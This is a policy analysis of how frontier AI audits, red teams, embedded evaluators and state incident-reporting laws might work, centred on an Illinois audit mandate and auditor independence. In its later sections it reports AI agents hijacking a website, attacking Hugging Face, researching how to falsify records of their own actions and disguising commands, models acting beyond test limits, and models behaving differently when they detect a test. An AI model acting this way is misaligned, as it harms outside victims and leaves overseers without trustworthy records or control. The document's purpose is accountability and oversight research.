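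Illinois could avoid the European problem of auditors withholding opinions by requiring them in advance to reach a conclusion even if the Attorney General is investigating the developer. Auditors might then ask for protection from lawsuits if the state later disagreed with their conclusions, which would be a fair exchange if it covered only honest mistakes.

OpenAI, a frontier developer, will soon go through the European process. Peers records that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine in August 2026. X's first audit report came out about 19 months after the Commission listed it. On that timetable OpenAI's would appear in early 2028, just after the Illinois duty begins. OpenAI already works with METR and Apollo, but the European audit covers matters such as illegal content, advertising and complaints, which neither group specialises in. If OpenAI hires an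 accounting firm for Europe, that firm will know the company's staff and records before it bids for the Illinois audit.

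## Can a market with so few clients support independent auditors?

Nineteen platforms and search engines bought audits in the first year of Europe's Digital Services Act, and the accounting firms that did most of the work had thousands of other clients. Only a handful of frontier AI developers will have to buy the Illinois audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes that evaluate frontier models employ perhaps a few hundred people in total. Many experts in the field also own shares in the companies. Developers decide who may test their models outside the audit, so one displeased client can end much of an evaluator's work.

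### Who will have to buy an audit in 2028

When the bill passed the Illinois Senate in May, CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* named Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies the bill would cover. The act almost certainly covers Google and xAI too. Coverage of Microsoft and Amazon is less certain. Both easily pass the revenue test and have published safety policies, but they also sell other companies' models, and the act covers them only if they have trained their own model above the computing threshold.

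A few others could join these seven. The law applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), so a Chinese group such as Alibaba would need an audit if it trained a large enough model. The law also counts the computing used in a model's original training run together with any later fine-tuning. A rich company that adapts someone else's very large open model might therefore qualify as a developer, although no court has considered this.

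A cautious guess for 2028 is six clients, and a generous one is ten. A firmer number should be available next year, when the state is due to start listing large developers.

### How much may one client pay?

An auditor that earns much of its income from one client has a strong reason not to upset it. The European Union's rules for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers therefore require a firm that receives more than 15 per cent of its fees from one such client for three years running to report this to the audit committee of the client's board and discuss how to protect the firm's independence. If the share stays above 15 per cent, the committee may let the firm continue for at most two more years.

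Illinois doesn't limit how much an auditor can depend on one client. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI audit firms avoid material dependence on any one client, but doesn't specify a percentage. Limits in other fields are typically 10 or 15 per cent, though according to the paper, a field this small might need a higher one.

A firm that audits *n* developers for equal fees and does no other work gets 1/*n* of its income from each. With all six developers as clients, it gets 16.7 per cent from each, which exceeds a 15 per cent limit. It would need a seventh client to bring the share down to 14.3 per cent.

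| Developers, paying equal fees | Share from each if one firm audits them all | Share from each if two firms split them | Firms that could live on these audits alone, 15% limit | Same, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 7.1% | 14.3% | 2 | 1 |
| 30 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 4 | 3 |

With ten developers, only one specialised firm could survive, and it would have to audit at least seven of them. Unequal fees make survival harder. If one developer paid twice as much as each of the others, it would supply 18.2 per cent of the income of a firm that audited all ten.

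Charging more doesn't help, because each client's share of a firm's income stays the same. Legislators could raise the limit on that share. Six developers could support one firm if the limit were 20 per cent and two if it were a third, but each of those two firms would lose a third of its income if one client left.

An auditor that meets the limit therefore needs substantial other business. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a moderately deep audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. At $1 million an audit, a firm with two such clients would need total income of about $6.7 million to keep each client at 15 per cent of its income, so $4.7 million would have to come from other work. Three such firms would need $14 million of other work between them, while their six audits would bring in $6 million. At $250,000 a year for each specialist, $6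 million would pay for 24 people for a year, roughly the size of METR's technical staff.

An auditor's other work must also come from clients it doesn't audit. If Apollo audited OpenAI and kept charging it for evaluations, or sold it monitoring tools, OpenAI's share of Apollo's income would rise.

A limit on the share of an auditor's money that can come from one client is easier for nonprofits to meet if it counts all income. The European rule counts only fees, so a nonprofit whose only paid job was a $1 million audit would get 100 per cent of its fees from that client, even if donors gave it another $19 million. The audit would be only 5 per cent of its total income. Any limit for AI auditors should probably count donations, or it would exclude some of the groups that are financially safest.

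The European procedure would give a new firm time to find other clients. A firm that started auditing developers in 2028 would face its first formal review after 2030. If a committee of the client's own board agreed, it could then continue until about the end of 2032.

### What a limit on fees would miss

A 15 per cent limit is a rough measure of how much an auditor would lose by offending a client. Sometimes it is a poor one. If a single firm audited all six developers and nobody else could do the work, it would break the limit but have little to fear, since a developer that must buy an audit could not go elsewhere. (It would also be a single point of failure if it did the job badly.)

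The limit can also miss dependence. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapse of Enron as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, but Enron supplied only about 1 per cent of Arthur Andersen's revenue. A limit on the whole firm would have missed the much greater dependence of the Houston office that handled the account.

Limiting the share of an audit firm's income that can come from one client does little when a large firm also sells other services to the companies it audits. Suppose a firm with revenue of $50 billion charges a developer $1 million for the Illinois audit and $40 million for consulting. The developer supplies less than 0.1 per cent of the firm's income, yet a harsh audit could lose the firm consulting work worth 40 times the audit fee. The European Union has separate rules for such services. It bans auditors from selling some of them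 to the companies they audit, including most tax advice and the design of controls over financial information. If an auditor sells other services to a company for three years in a row, their total is capped at 70 per cent of the average audit fee, which would be $700,000 in this example.

Illinois has no equivalent, unless a court reads its ban on financial interests broadly. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets the ban as allowing no financial interest "other than payment for the service". Under that interpretation, a large consulting contract might disqualify an accounting firm.

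Shares create another kind of dependence. The Illinois ban applies to the audit firm and apparently not to its staff, so a former Anthropic engineer who still held shares in the company could probably work on its audit if the report disclosed them. If those shares were worth $5 million, a report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 per cent would cost the engineer $50,000. Shares in a rival would give the engineer the opposite incentive. Because there are so few developers, a specialist who has worked at one usually has a view on the others.

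*Frontier AI Auditing* admits that its ban on lead auditors with direct shares in the audited company is awkward to apply. Anyone who owns a fund that tracks the stock market has a small stake in Google and Microsoft, and former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares at short notice. As a compromise, the paper would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. A subcontractor with a conflict of interest could then do the real work under a lead auditor's name. The paper suggests having lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved financial audits and that Illinois already requires.

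An auditor's dependence on developers for access is the hardest kind to regulate because no money changes hands. Illinois developers must open their files to the auditor but have no duty to keep inviting it to test models before release. An evaluator that wrote a critical audit might therefore no longer be invited to do the testing that makes it worth hiring. The groups that do the most technical work inside the companies would have the most to lose.

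### Could there be more clients?

The simplest remedy is to cover more developers. Mondaq reports a projection that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Illinois, however, requires one annual audit per developer, not per model, so seven companies with four large models each would account for 28 models and buy only seven audits. Cheaper computing should bring in more companies, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), but three specialised audit firms would need 21 companies as clients.

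Legislators could increase the number of audit clients sooner by lowering the thresholds for mandatory audits. This would bring in smaller companies, some of which might drop a product because they could not manage even a light audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of this, and also that a sudden rise in demand encourages poor work. Poor work would defeat the purpose of adding clients, which is to produce better auditors.

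The thousands of hospitals, banks and software companies that build on frontier models may be a better source of income for auditors, since they might want their own systems checked. An audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had audited the underlying model, so the two kinds of work support each other. But a firm that earns 70 per cent of its income from checking hospital chatbots will hire people who are good at that, and may struggle to keep anyone who can examine a frontier model.

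### Would insurers or customers pay?

Insurers look like natural buyers of audits because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how audits would give insurers the data they need to price AI risks, and how businesses using audited models would get better terms. The company AIUC has already proposed an underwriting standard along these lines.

Many insurers are currently unsure whether they cover AI. Some want to exclude harms caused by AI from ordinary policies, but they often need a government's approval first. The paper asks governments to approve or reject these requests quickly and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to buy explicit cover. Governments helped clear up similar confusion over insurance for cyberattacks.

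Even then, insurers would mostly care about risks other than the catastrophes that the Illinois act concerns. According to the paper, insurance will probably work best for everyday failures in the use of AI, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Catastrophes are the hardest risks for insurers to price, and insurers may be unable to pay for them. An insurer would also have little reason to fund research into a disaster that its policy excludes.

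Having insurers buy the audits would also leave auditors dependent on a few clients. If two insurers bought all six audits from one firm, each would supply half of its income. This would still be an improvement, because insurers want accurate reports about the risks they cover, but it would bias the firm towards the findings insurers prefer.

Customers such as banks would rather wait for a competitor to pay for an audit of OpenAI than share the cost, because they would all get the same report. Governments are large enough customers to avoid this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a purchasing rule for them, strictest in health and defence, which could add clients by covering developers below Illinois's $500 million threshold. The rule would miss any developer that sells nothing to governments, and some, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not make selling products a priority at all.

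### Would two auditors be better than one?

Accounting firms and evaluators each have what the other lacks, so a joint audit is an obvious idea. The Malackowskis argue in The Korea Times that accounting firms will have no trouble hiring technical people, and that the hard part is fitting frontier expertise into an audit method that meets professional standards.

France has long required companies that publish group accounts to hire two audit firms, which share the work and sign one opinion. *Mandated joint audits* (Biswas, Lont and colleagues, 2026) uses a large sample of European companies to estimate what would happen if Britain required joint audits of its largest listed companies, as its competition authority had proposed. French companies paid higher fees, which Biswas and colleagues attribute to extra work, and had lower audit risk, meaning less chance that an auditor approved misleading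 accounts. The measures of quality are indirect, and France differs from its neighbours in other ways, but the result suggests that a second auditor has some benefit.

The French pairs are both accounting firms, so each can judge the other's work. If KPMG reviewed a developer's controls while METR examined its model tests, neither could check the other's work very well, so the pair would provide broader coverage but not a second opinion.

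Joint audits do little to reduce fee dependence when there are only six developers. An evaluator that takes half the fee on all six audits still gets 16.7 per cent of its income from each, above the 15 per cent limit. Joint audits help when there are seven or more developers. With seven, two specialised firms could each audit all of them and stay within the limit, whereas with single audits only one firm could.

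A subcontracted evaluator depends on the accounting firm that pays it, even though none of its income comes directly from the developer. The accounting firm wants to keep the developer as a client, and it can drop a difficult subcontractor without the developer having to ask. Requiring the developer's regulator to approve any change of technical partner would reduce this risk. Having the evaluator and the accounting firm sign separately would also help, since the evaluator could then publish a disagreement.

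### A private profession with a public overseer

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most detailed plan for the profession. Under this plan, private auditors, some of them nonprofits, would examine whole companies, including their internal use of AI, their security and how they make safety decisions. Each report would state one of four levels of assurance, so that readers knew how much the auditor had accepted without checking.

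| Level | What the auditor could detect | Who would audit | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glaring faults; the auditor mostly believes what the company tells it | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Carelessness, selective use of test results, gaps between policy and practice | Approved auditors with several sources of revenue | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several approved auditors over several years, with someone other than the developer paying | Several million dollars a year |
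| 4 | Deliberate deception by a well-resourced company | Approved lead auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

The plan makes level 1 the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, the paper described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible. It described METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks as one of the first level 1 audits.

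Findings would lapse when a model changed enough to invalidate them. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would hold the refusal against it, whereas Europe's platform auditors have often given no opinion on difficult points. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American PCAOB, would write standards, inspect audits, fine bad auditors and revoke their licence to audit. It would be a nonprofit so that it could pay higher salaries than a government does, and its standards would need official approval. Several governments might appoint its board so that no single government controlled it.

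The plan's authors include people who might sell audits, among them staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo, Transluce, UL Solutions and AIUC, although not all of them endorse every claim. Their interest is a reason to look closely at the parts that would increase demand for audits, but it doesn't make the plan wrong, and few other people know the work as well.

A bigger objection is that the market is too small for the plan. Level 2 requires auditors to have diverse revenue, which the six developers can't provide. The overseer would also have to recruit its own experts from the same few hundred people, and it might end up with as many inspectors as there are auditors at the firms it inspects. Training academics would help, but those with the strongest records often have ties to developers too.

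Auditors also have little to audit against while the law lets developers write their own standards. An expensive level 3 audit of a vague policy would show with high confidence only that the company had met its own loose commitments. The plan leaves open who should pay for audits. It lists levies, insurers and funds run by a regulator as alternatives to payment by the developer, recommends none of them, and calls for progress by the end of 2026.

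### Should governments do the auditing?

Public auditors avoid the problem of relying on fees from a few clients. Stein and colleagues found that American public bodies do more of the auditing where an industry has few companies and its failures could badly harm outsiders. In aviation, officials help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors test the products and officials oversee the auditors. Frontier AI looks much more like aviation in both its number of companies and the harm its failures could cause. The study shows which arrangements governments have chosen, but it did not compare how well they work.

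*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should be mainly private because most governments struggle to recruit specialists and keep up with new models, and because one institution would otherwise hold too much power over AI. The argument about power is stronger. Britain is a counterexample to the recruitment argument. By the paper's own figures, the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR and Apollo together have at most about 70 people.

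Stein and colleagues suggest paying for public and outside auditors through a mix of taxes and industry fees. New York and Illinois both charge large developers for the cost of running their AI laws (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026), so either state could collect the industry fees through the same charge (see "Does it help if the audited company does not choose or pay the auditor?").

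A public institute that tests models for free could take work from private evaluators such as Apollo. Developers would have less reason to pay for similar tests, especially since the institute's staff may know classified details about weapons. The institute also hires from the same small pool of specialists. Nobody seems to have documented a case of this, and demand for testing may be growing fast enough to support both. The Illinois audit is fairly safe from this competition, because testing a model does not establish whether its developer kept its promises.

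A specialised auditor also needs income from sources other than the companies it audits. The firm with two clients had to find $4.7 million a year in such income, and testing models for smaller developers is the work it is best placed to sell. If an institute offered that testing for free, the firm could lose this income and breach the fee limit while keeping all its audits.

An institute could instead buy tests from private evaluators, as the European AI Office does from METR on a small scale. A $4.7 million contract would reduce each of the firm's two audit clients to 15 per cent of its income. The government would then supply the other 70 per cent, which would protect the firm from pressure by developers only as long as the government wanted to hear unfavourable findings about them.

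## What happens to outside red teams when testing becomes compulsory?

The Illinois act requires developers to buy an audit but not to let anyone attack a model or measure what it can do. Red teams and evaluators will still work by invitation in 2028 unless another law, such as the Massachusetts bill, makes their work compulsory. How much such a law would change depends on the terms that red teams and evaluators accept now, which developers mostly write.

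### Extra hands or a check

Developers restrict what evaluators may publish partly because they fear losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Some of this caution is justified. Outside testers often get a model with weakened safeguards so they can measure what it could do without those safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted beyond the limits of tests run by two outside partners. Attackers also stole one of METR's access keys this year, although the key only gave access to public models and METR believes no sensitive information got out (*Updates*). But a developer's trade secrets are often the same facts that an outsider needs to judge the risk.

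Outside red teams also have little time. METR spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and three weeks attacking those at OpenAI. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had so much material and so few days that they handed much of the reading to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

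The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, sorts outside work on models by its purpose:

| Purpose | What the outsider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeats the developer's tests, or reviews its methods and reasoning | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Robustness | Tests the model by methods of its own choosing, or attacks the safeguards | Apollo's tests for scheming |
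| Supplementation | Designs tests for the developer's own staff to use, or adds capacity at busy times | A biosecurity specialist writing a test for a developer that employs none |

Confirmation and robustness work can show that a developer is wrong, while supplementation gives the developer outside help with its own testing. Developers need that help, especially in biology, but a law that required only "outside testing" would let them comply through supplementation alone.

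The distinction between independent assessors and contractors is already blurred in practice. One of the four independent assessors OpenAI named in November was Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Its work will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish findings. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work.

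Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, instead distinguishes between producing facts about a model and weighing evidence produced by others. He doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills differ. An Illinois auditor will mostly weigh evidence, while a red team produces it, so an audit is a poor substitute for a red team's work and might even need it. Audits could still draw money or staff away from red teams.

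### The EU's rule and its way out

Europe has come closest to requiring outside tests of frontier models. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. An early draft of the code asked for "sufficient independent expert testing" by the EU's AI Office and outside evaluators before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

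The final text, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is more detailed. Qualified independent outsiders must evaluate the model for serious risks, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must give them adequate computing power, information and model access, including, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. For most tests the code suggests at least 20 business days, a week more than METR had for either monitoring system. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which stops them from learning the test questions.

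The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as an earlier one that already meets the code's conditions. The second is when it searches early and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days, plus prompt notice to any evaluators the developer has identified. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

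The search exception closely follows Soder and Oueslati's earlier proposal. They wanted to combine it with grants and an official accreditation scheme so that fewer searches would fail each year.

The exception could encourage a group to train evaluators in a neglected field. Once one group qualifies, developers can no longer honestly report that they found nobody, so that group could gain several clients at once. But the developer writes the call and negotiates the terms. It could offer a low fee or an awkward start date, or treat its own security demands as the test of who is qualified, and then report that nobody suitable came forward.

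An AI developer that cannot find an outside auditor can still release its product, unlike a medical device maker without a certifier. This avoids another backlog in Europe of products awaiting review, but it also gives developers little reason to help end the shortage of auditors.

One remedy would be to charge developers that use the exception. Suppose ten developers need a test for harmful manipulation and no group can run it. Under the code, they save the cost of the test. If each paid the test's likely price, say €200,000, into a training fund, the €2 million would employ eight specialists for a year at €250,000 each. The AI Office could also publish a list of failed searches for testers, so that new groups could see which tests lack a provider.

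The exception may matter more as the number of models grows. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed the rules would cover 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the act's computing threshold within a few years.

### Moving the evaluators inside

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei wanted embedded evaluators partly so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in frontier development, as Krywko describes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same month, and California's order suggested a similar role for IVOs. At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and did not specify how such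 reviews should work.

The best argument for giving evaluators access inside AI companies is that outside tests are becoming less informative. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt their behaviour. An evaluator inside the company can examine how a model was trained and what it did during ordinary work, when it had less reason to suspect a test.

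In August, Transluce found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI company, though the effect was small on average. An embedded evaluator who only questioned a model from a staff account might therefore get more cautious answers than other users do, so access to records of other people's use is probably more useful than working inside the company.

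In negotiations over the terms, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports. The measures under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The bar on working at two companies would be expensive for a small evaluator, because the market has perhaps six clients. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

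Anthropic's arrangement with METR took effect in October, and OpenAI announced its own in November. The table compares METR's terms, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), with Apollo's, as reported by Mother Jones and Mowshowitz.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
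|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share what they would share with a colleague who works on alignment risk | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publishing | No veto; OpenAI's rival may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | No redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable; remarks by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |

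METR may also dispute Anthropic's redactions in public. Its embedded team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This protects secrets, but the team cannot ask colleagues elsewhere at METR for a second opinion on its findings.

Other outside evaluators working with Anthropic have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval before publishing. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio wider rights after that review.

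OpenAI's programme disappointed several researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The company says that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until OpenAI fired him, thinks the company is retreating from Altman's promise.

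Sceptics of embedding predicted that evaluators would befriend their hosts. A milder form of this problem has already appeared without embedding. METR and Redwood said that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their account of the Hugging Face attack, though they stood by the findings. Shlegeris says that losing official access would be a pity for Redwood but would not threaten its survival, which is a good reason to include people on a team whose organisations don't depend on that access.

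Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners. There are also fewer evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people trying to keep pace with a whole company will leave much unread, though he would still rather have them there.

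No law required any of this access, and it grew in the months after Illinois passed its act. That growth is only weak evidence that the mandate isn't already crowding out voluntary testing, because the audits have not started and the Hugging Face attack is a much likelier cause than anything in Illinois. Donors have not lost interest either. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August, although Pritzker signed the act only about five weeks before that period ended.

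### What happened when penetration tests became compulsory

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a company's computers, and the closest equivalent to an AI red-team exercise. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has required many businesses that handle card data to have one every year since 2004. Card companies enforce the standard through contracts. The tester needs no official credential and can even be an employee, but must be independent of the people who run the systems.

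For about a decade the standard prescribed no particular testing method, so sellers could offer an automated scan, which lists known weaknesses without anyone trying to exploit them, in place of several days' work by a skilled attacker. A shop that wanted only the paperwork had no reason to pay for more. The 2013 version of the standard required a documented method, and in 2015 the council that runs the standard issued guidance explaining the difference between a scan and a test, which suggests that some buyers had been getting scans instead of tests.

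The number of firms calling themselves testers is therefore a poor guide to what the card rule created. Accreditation developed separately. CREST, a British nonprofit founded in 2006, assesses testing firms and examines individual testers, but the card standard does not require its approval.

The EU took more care with banks. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required selected financial institutions to have skilled attackers imitate real criminals against their live systems at least every three years. The testers must carry insurance and either be certified or follow a formal code of conduct. The most significant banks must use outside testers. Other institutions can use their own staff with official approval, but must use outside testers at least every third time. The authorities approve the scope of each test and confirm afterwards that the test met the rules.

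The European Central Bank published a voluntary version of this test in 2018, so testers and supervisors had years to practise before the law arrived. AI has no equivalent yet. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Nicholas Carlini, a former penetration tester then at Google DeepMind, contrasted the settled routines of penetration testing with the improvised way he reported flaws in AI models.

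Like banks, frontier developers are few and large, and mistakes in overseeing them are dangerous, but the Illinois audit works more like the payment card standard. A card assessor checks that the annual test took place, and an Illinois auditor will similarly check that the developer ran the tests it promised. If a developer's framework promises only "external red-teaming", a few days' work by the cheapest bidder might satisfy it, and specialist red teams would have to compete with that price. A mandate that specified the time, access and method, as the EU code partly does, would protect specialists better than one that only required a test.

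### Who buys the testers

Security companies have been buying firms that test or protect AI systems. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, F5 bought CalypsoAI, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software many companies use to attack their own AI applications.

These deals affect independence in different ways. Lakera's tests now come from a company that also sells the defences a customer would need after a bad result. Promptfoo's software still works on any developer's models, but when someone uses it on OpenAI's, OpenAI owns both the model and the test. The audit mandate is unlikely to have caused the deals, because most came before Illinois passed its law and the buyers probably wanted products for businesses adopting AI. But guaranteed demand from a mandate would make the remaining firms more attractive to buy.

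Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, a London AI company, in January 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Faculty is now leading Accenture's work as Anthropic's embedded evaluator, and Anthropic will pay for that work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. The evaluators' letter argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Faculty might have met that condition more easily on its own.

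Goodfire is one of OpenAI's four independent assessors. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays. Neither Illinois nor California stops a developer from buying an evaluator. A nonprofit such as METR has some protection because it has no shares to sell.

### Testers nobody hired

Speakers at the Stanford workshop largely agreed that people who test models without a contract need a "safe harbour", meaning protection from company or legal penalties for research done in good faith. Software security already has much of this, and many companies invite outsiders to report flaws and pay them for it. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that protections written for security testing need to cover bias, toxic output and other harms that are not security flaws.

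Compulsory testing has not reliably brought legal protection for outside researchers. The US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law only in 2022, 18 years after the card industry made penetration tests compulsory. The Digital Services Act's main new right for researchers also came long after its audits. Drafters have to write the protection into the law, and Illinois's drafters did not.

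The EU code protects outside red teams, at least in part. Besides the tests before release, it requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to released models and to promise not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. These evaluators are volunteers who must apply and meet the developer's published criteria. The promise does not cover anyone the developer rejected or who never applied.

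A mandate could also make work harder for uninvited testers. Developers could argue that their official auditors and evaluators make a safe harbour unnecessary, and the groups they host have little to gain from campaigning for others. But those groups cannot fully replace uninvited testers, who use ordinary accounts, see the model as the public gets it, and need nobody's approval to choose what to test.

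## Do official incident rules replace independent watchdogs?

Unlike audits and red-team tests, incidents don't happen on dates the developer has agreed to, and whoever investigates one depends on what the company recorded and is willing to hand over. California has required frontier developers to report the most serious incidents to the state since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow. These reports could give outside watchdogs better information, but they could also give companies a reason to report only to the state, in confidence.

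### Who watches for AI incidents now

Volunteers and nonprofits keep most of the public record of AI incidents. Members of the public send news stories to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project started in 2020, and its editors have sorted them into more than 1,000 incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has used software since 2023 to scan the news and group articles about the same event. Both depend on someone else making an incident public first.

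Journalists and campaigners do some of the watchdog work. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May 2026 in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore California's SB 53, when it released a coding model, Fortune (2026) reported.

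Evaluators see incidents that never reach the news. METR documented dozens in a study of four developers, according to The Decoder. In July METR asked AI companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, was the first outsider to raise the alarm. It stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer and did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face then published a technical account with code and evidence from its systems, four weeks before OpenAI published a less technical one. An incident that harmed nobody outside the developer would have had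 no outside victim to report it.

### What three states require

The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in identical words (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

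California's statute, as published on Counsel Stack, gives developers more time to report incidents than New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) or Illinois's rules do. Illinois also requires developers to notify the Attorney General.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
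| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine |
| First public summary due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

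The reports can contain very little information. A developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. The agencies must review the reports they receive, but none of the three reporting sections lets them enter a developer's offices, demand its records or send in investigators.

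All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the version of the Illinois bill on the General Assembly's website also exempts any unredacted audit report or auditor's notes that reach the state. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government, but the public gets only a yearly summary that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal that takes confidential incident reports from the public as well as developers. An outside watchdog can therefore send information to the state, but has no right to learn what the state did with it.

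### The attack that did not have to be reported

The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of SB 53. On 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Arnold and Llerena had been less certain in July. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. But they thought increased catastrophic risk would be hard to show, and nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

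METR answered that last question on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing. The agents had extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined, an agent had disguised what a command did, though only in small trials. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived their developer, but not the case on catastrophic risk. Under the law, a developer should know such facts before deciding whether to report, but outsiders took a month to establish them. The state does not seem to have changed its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

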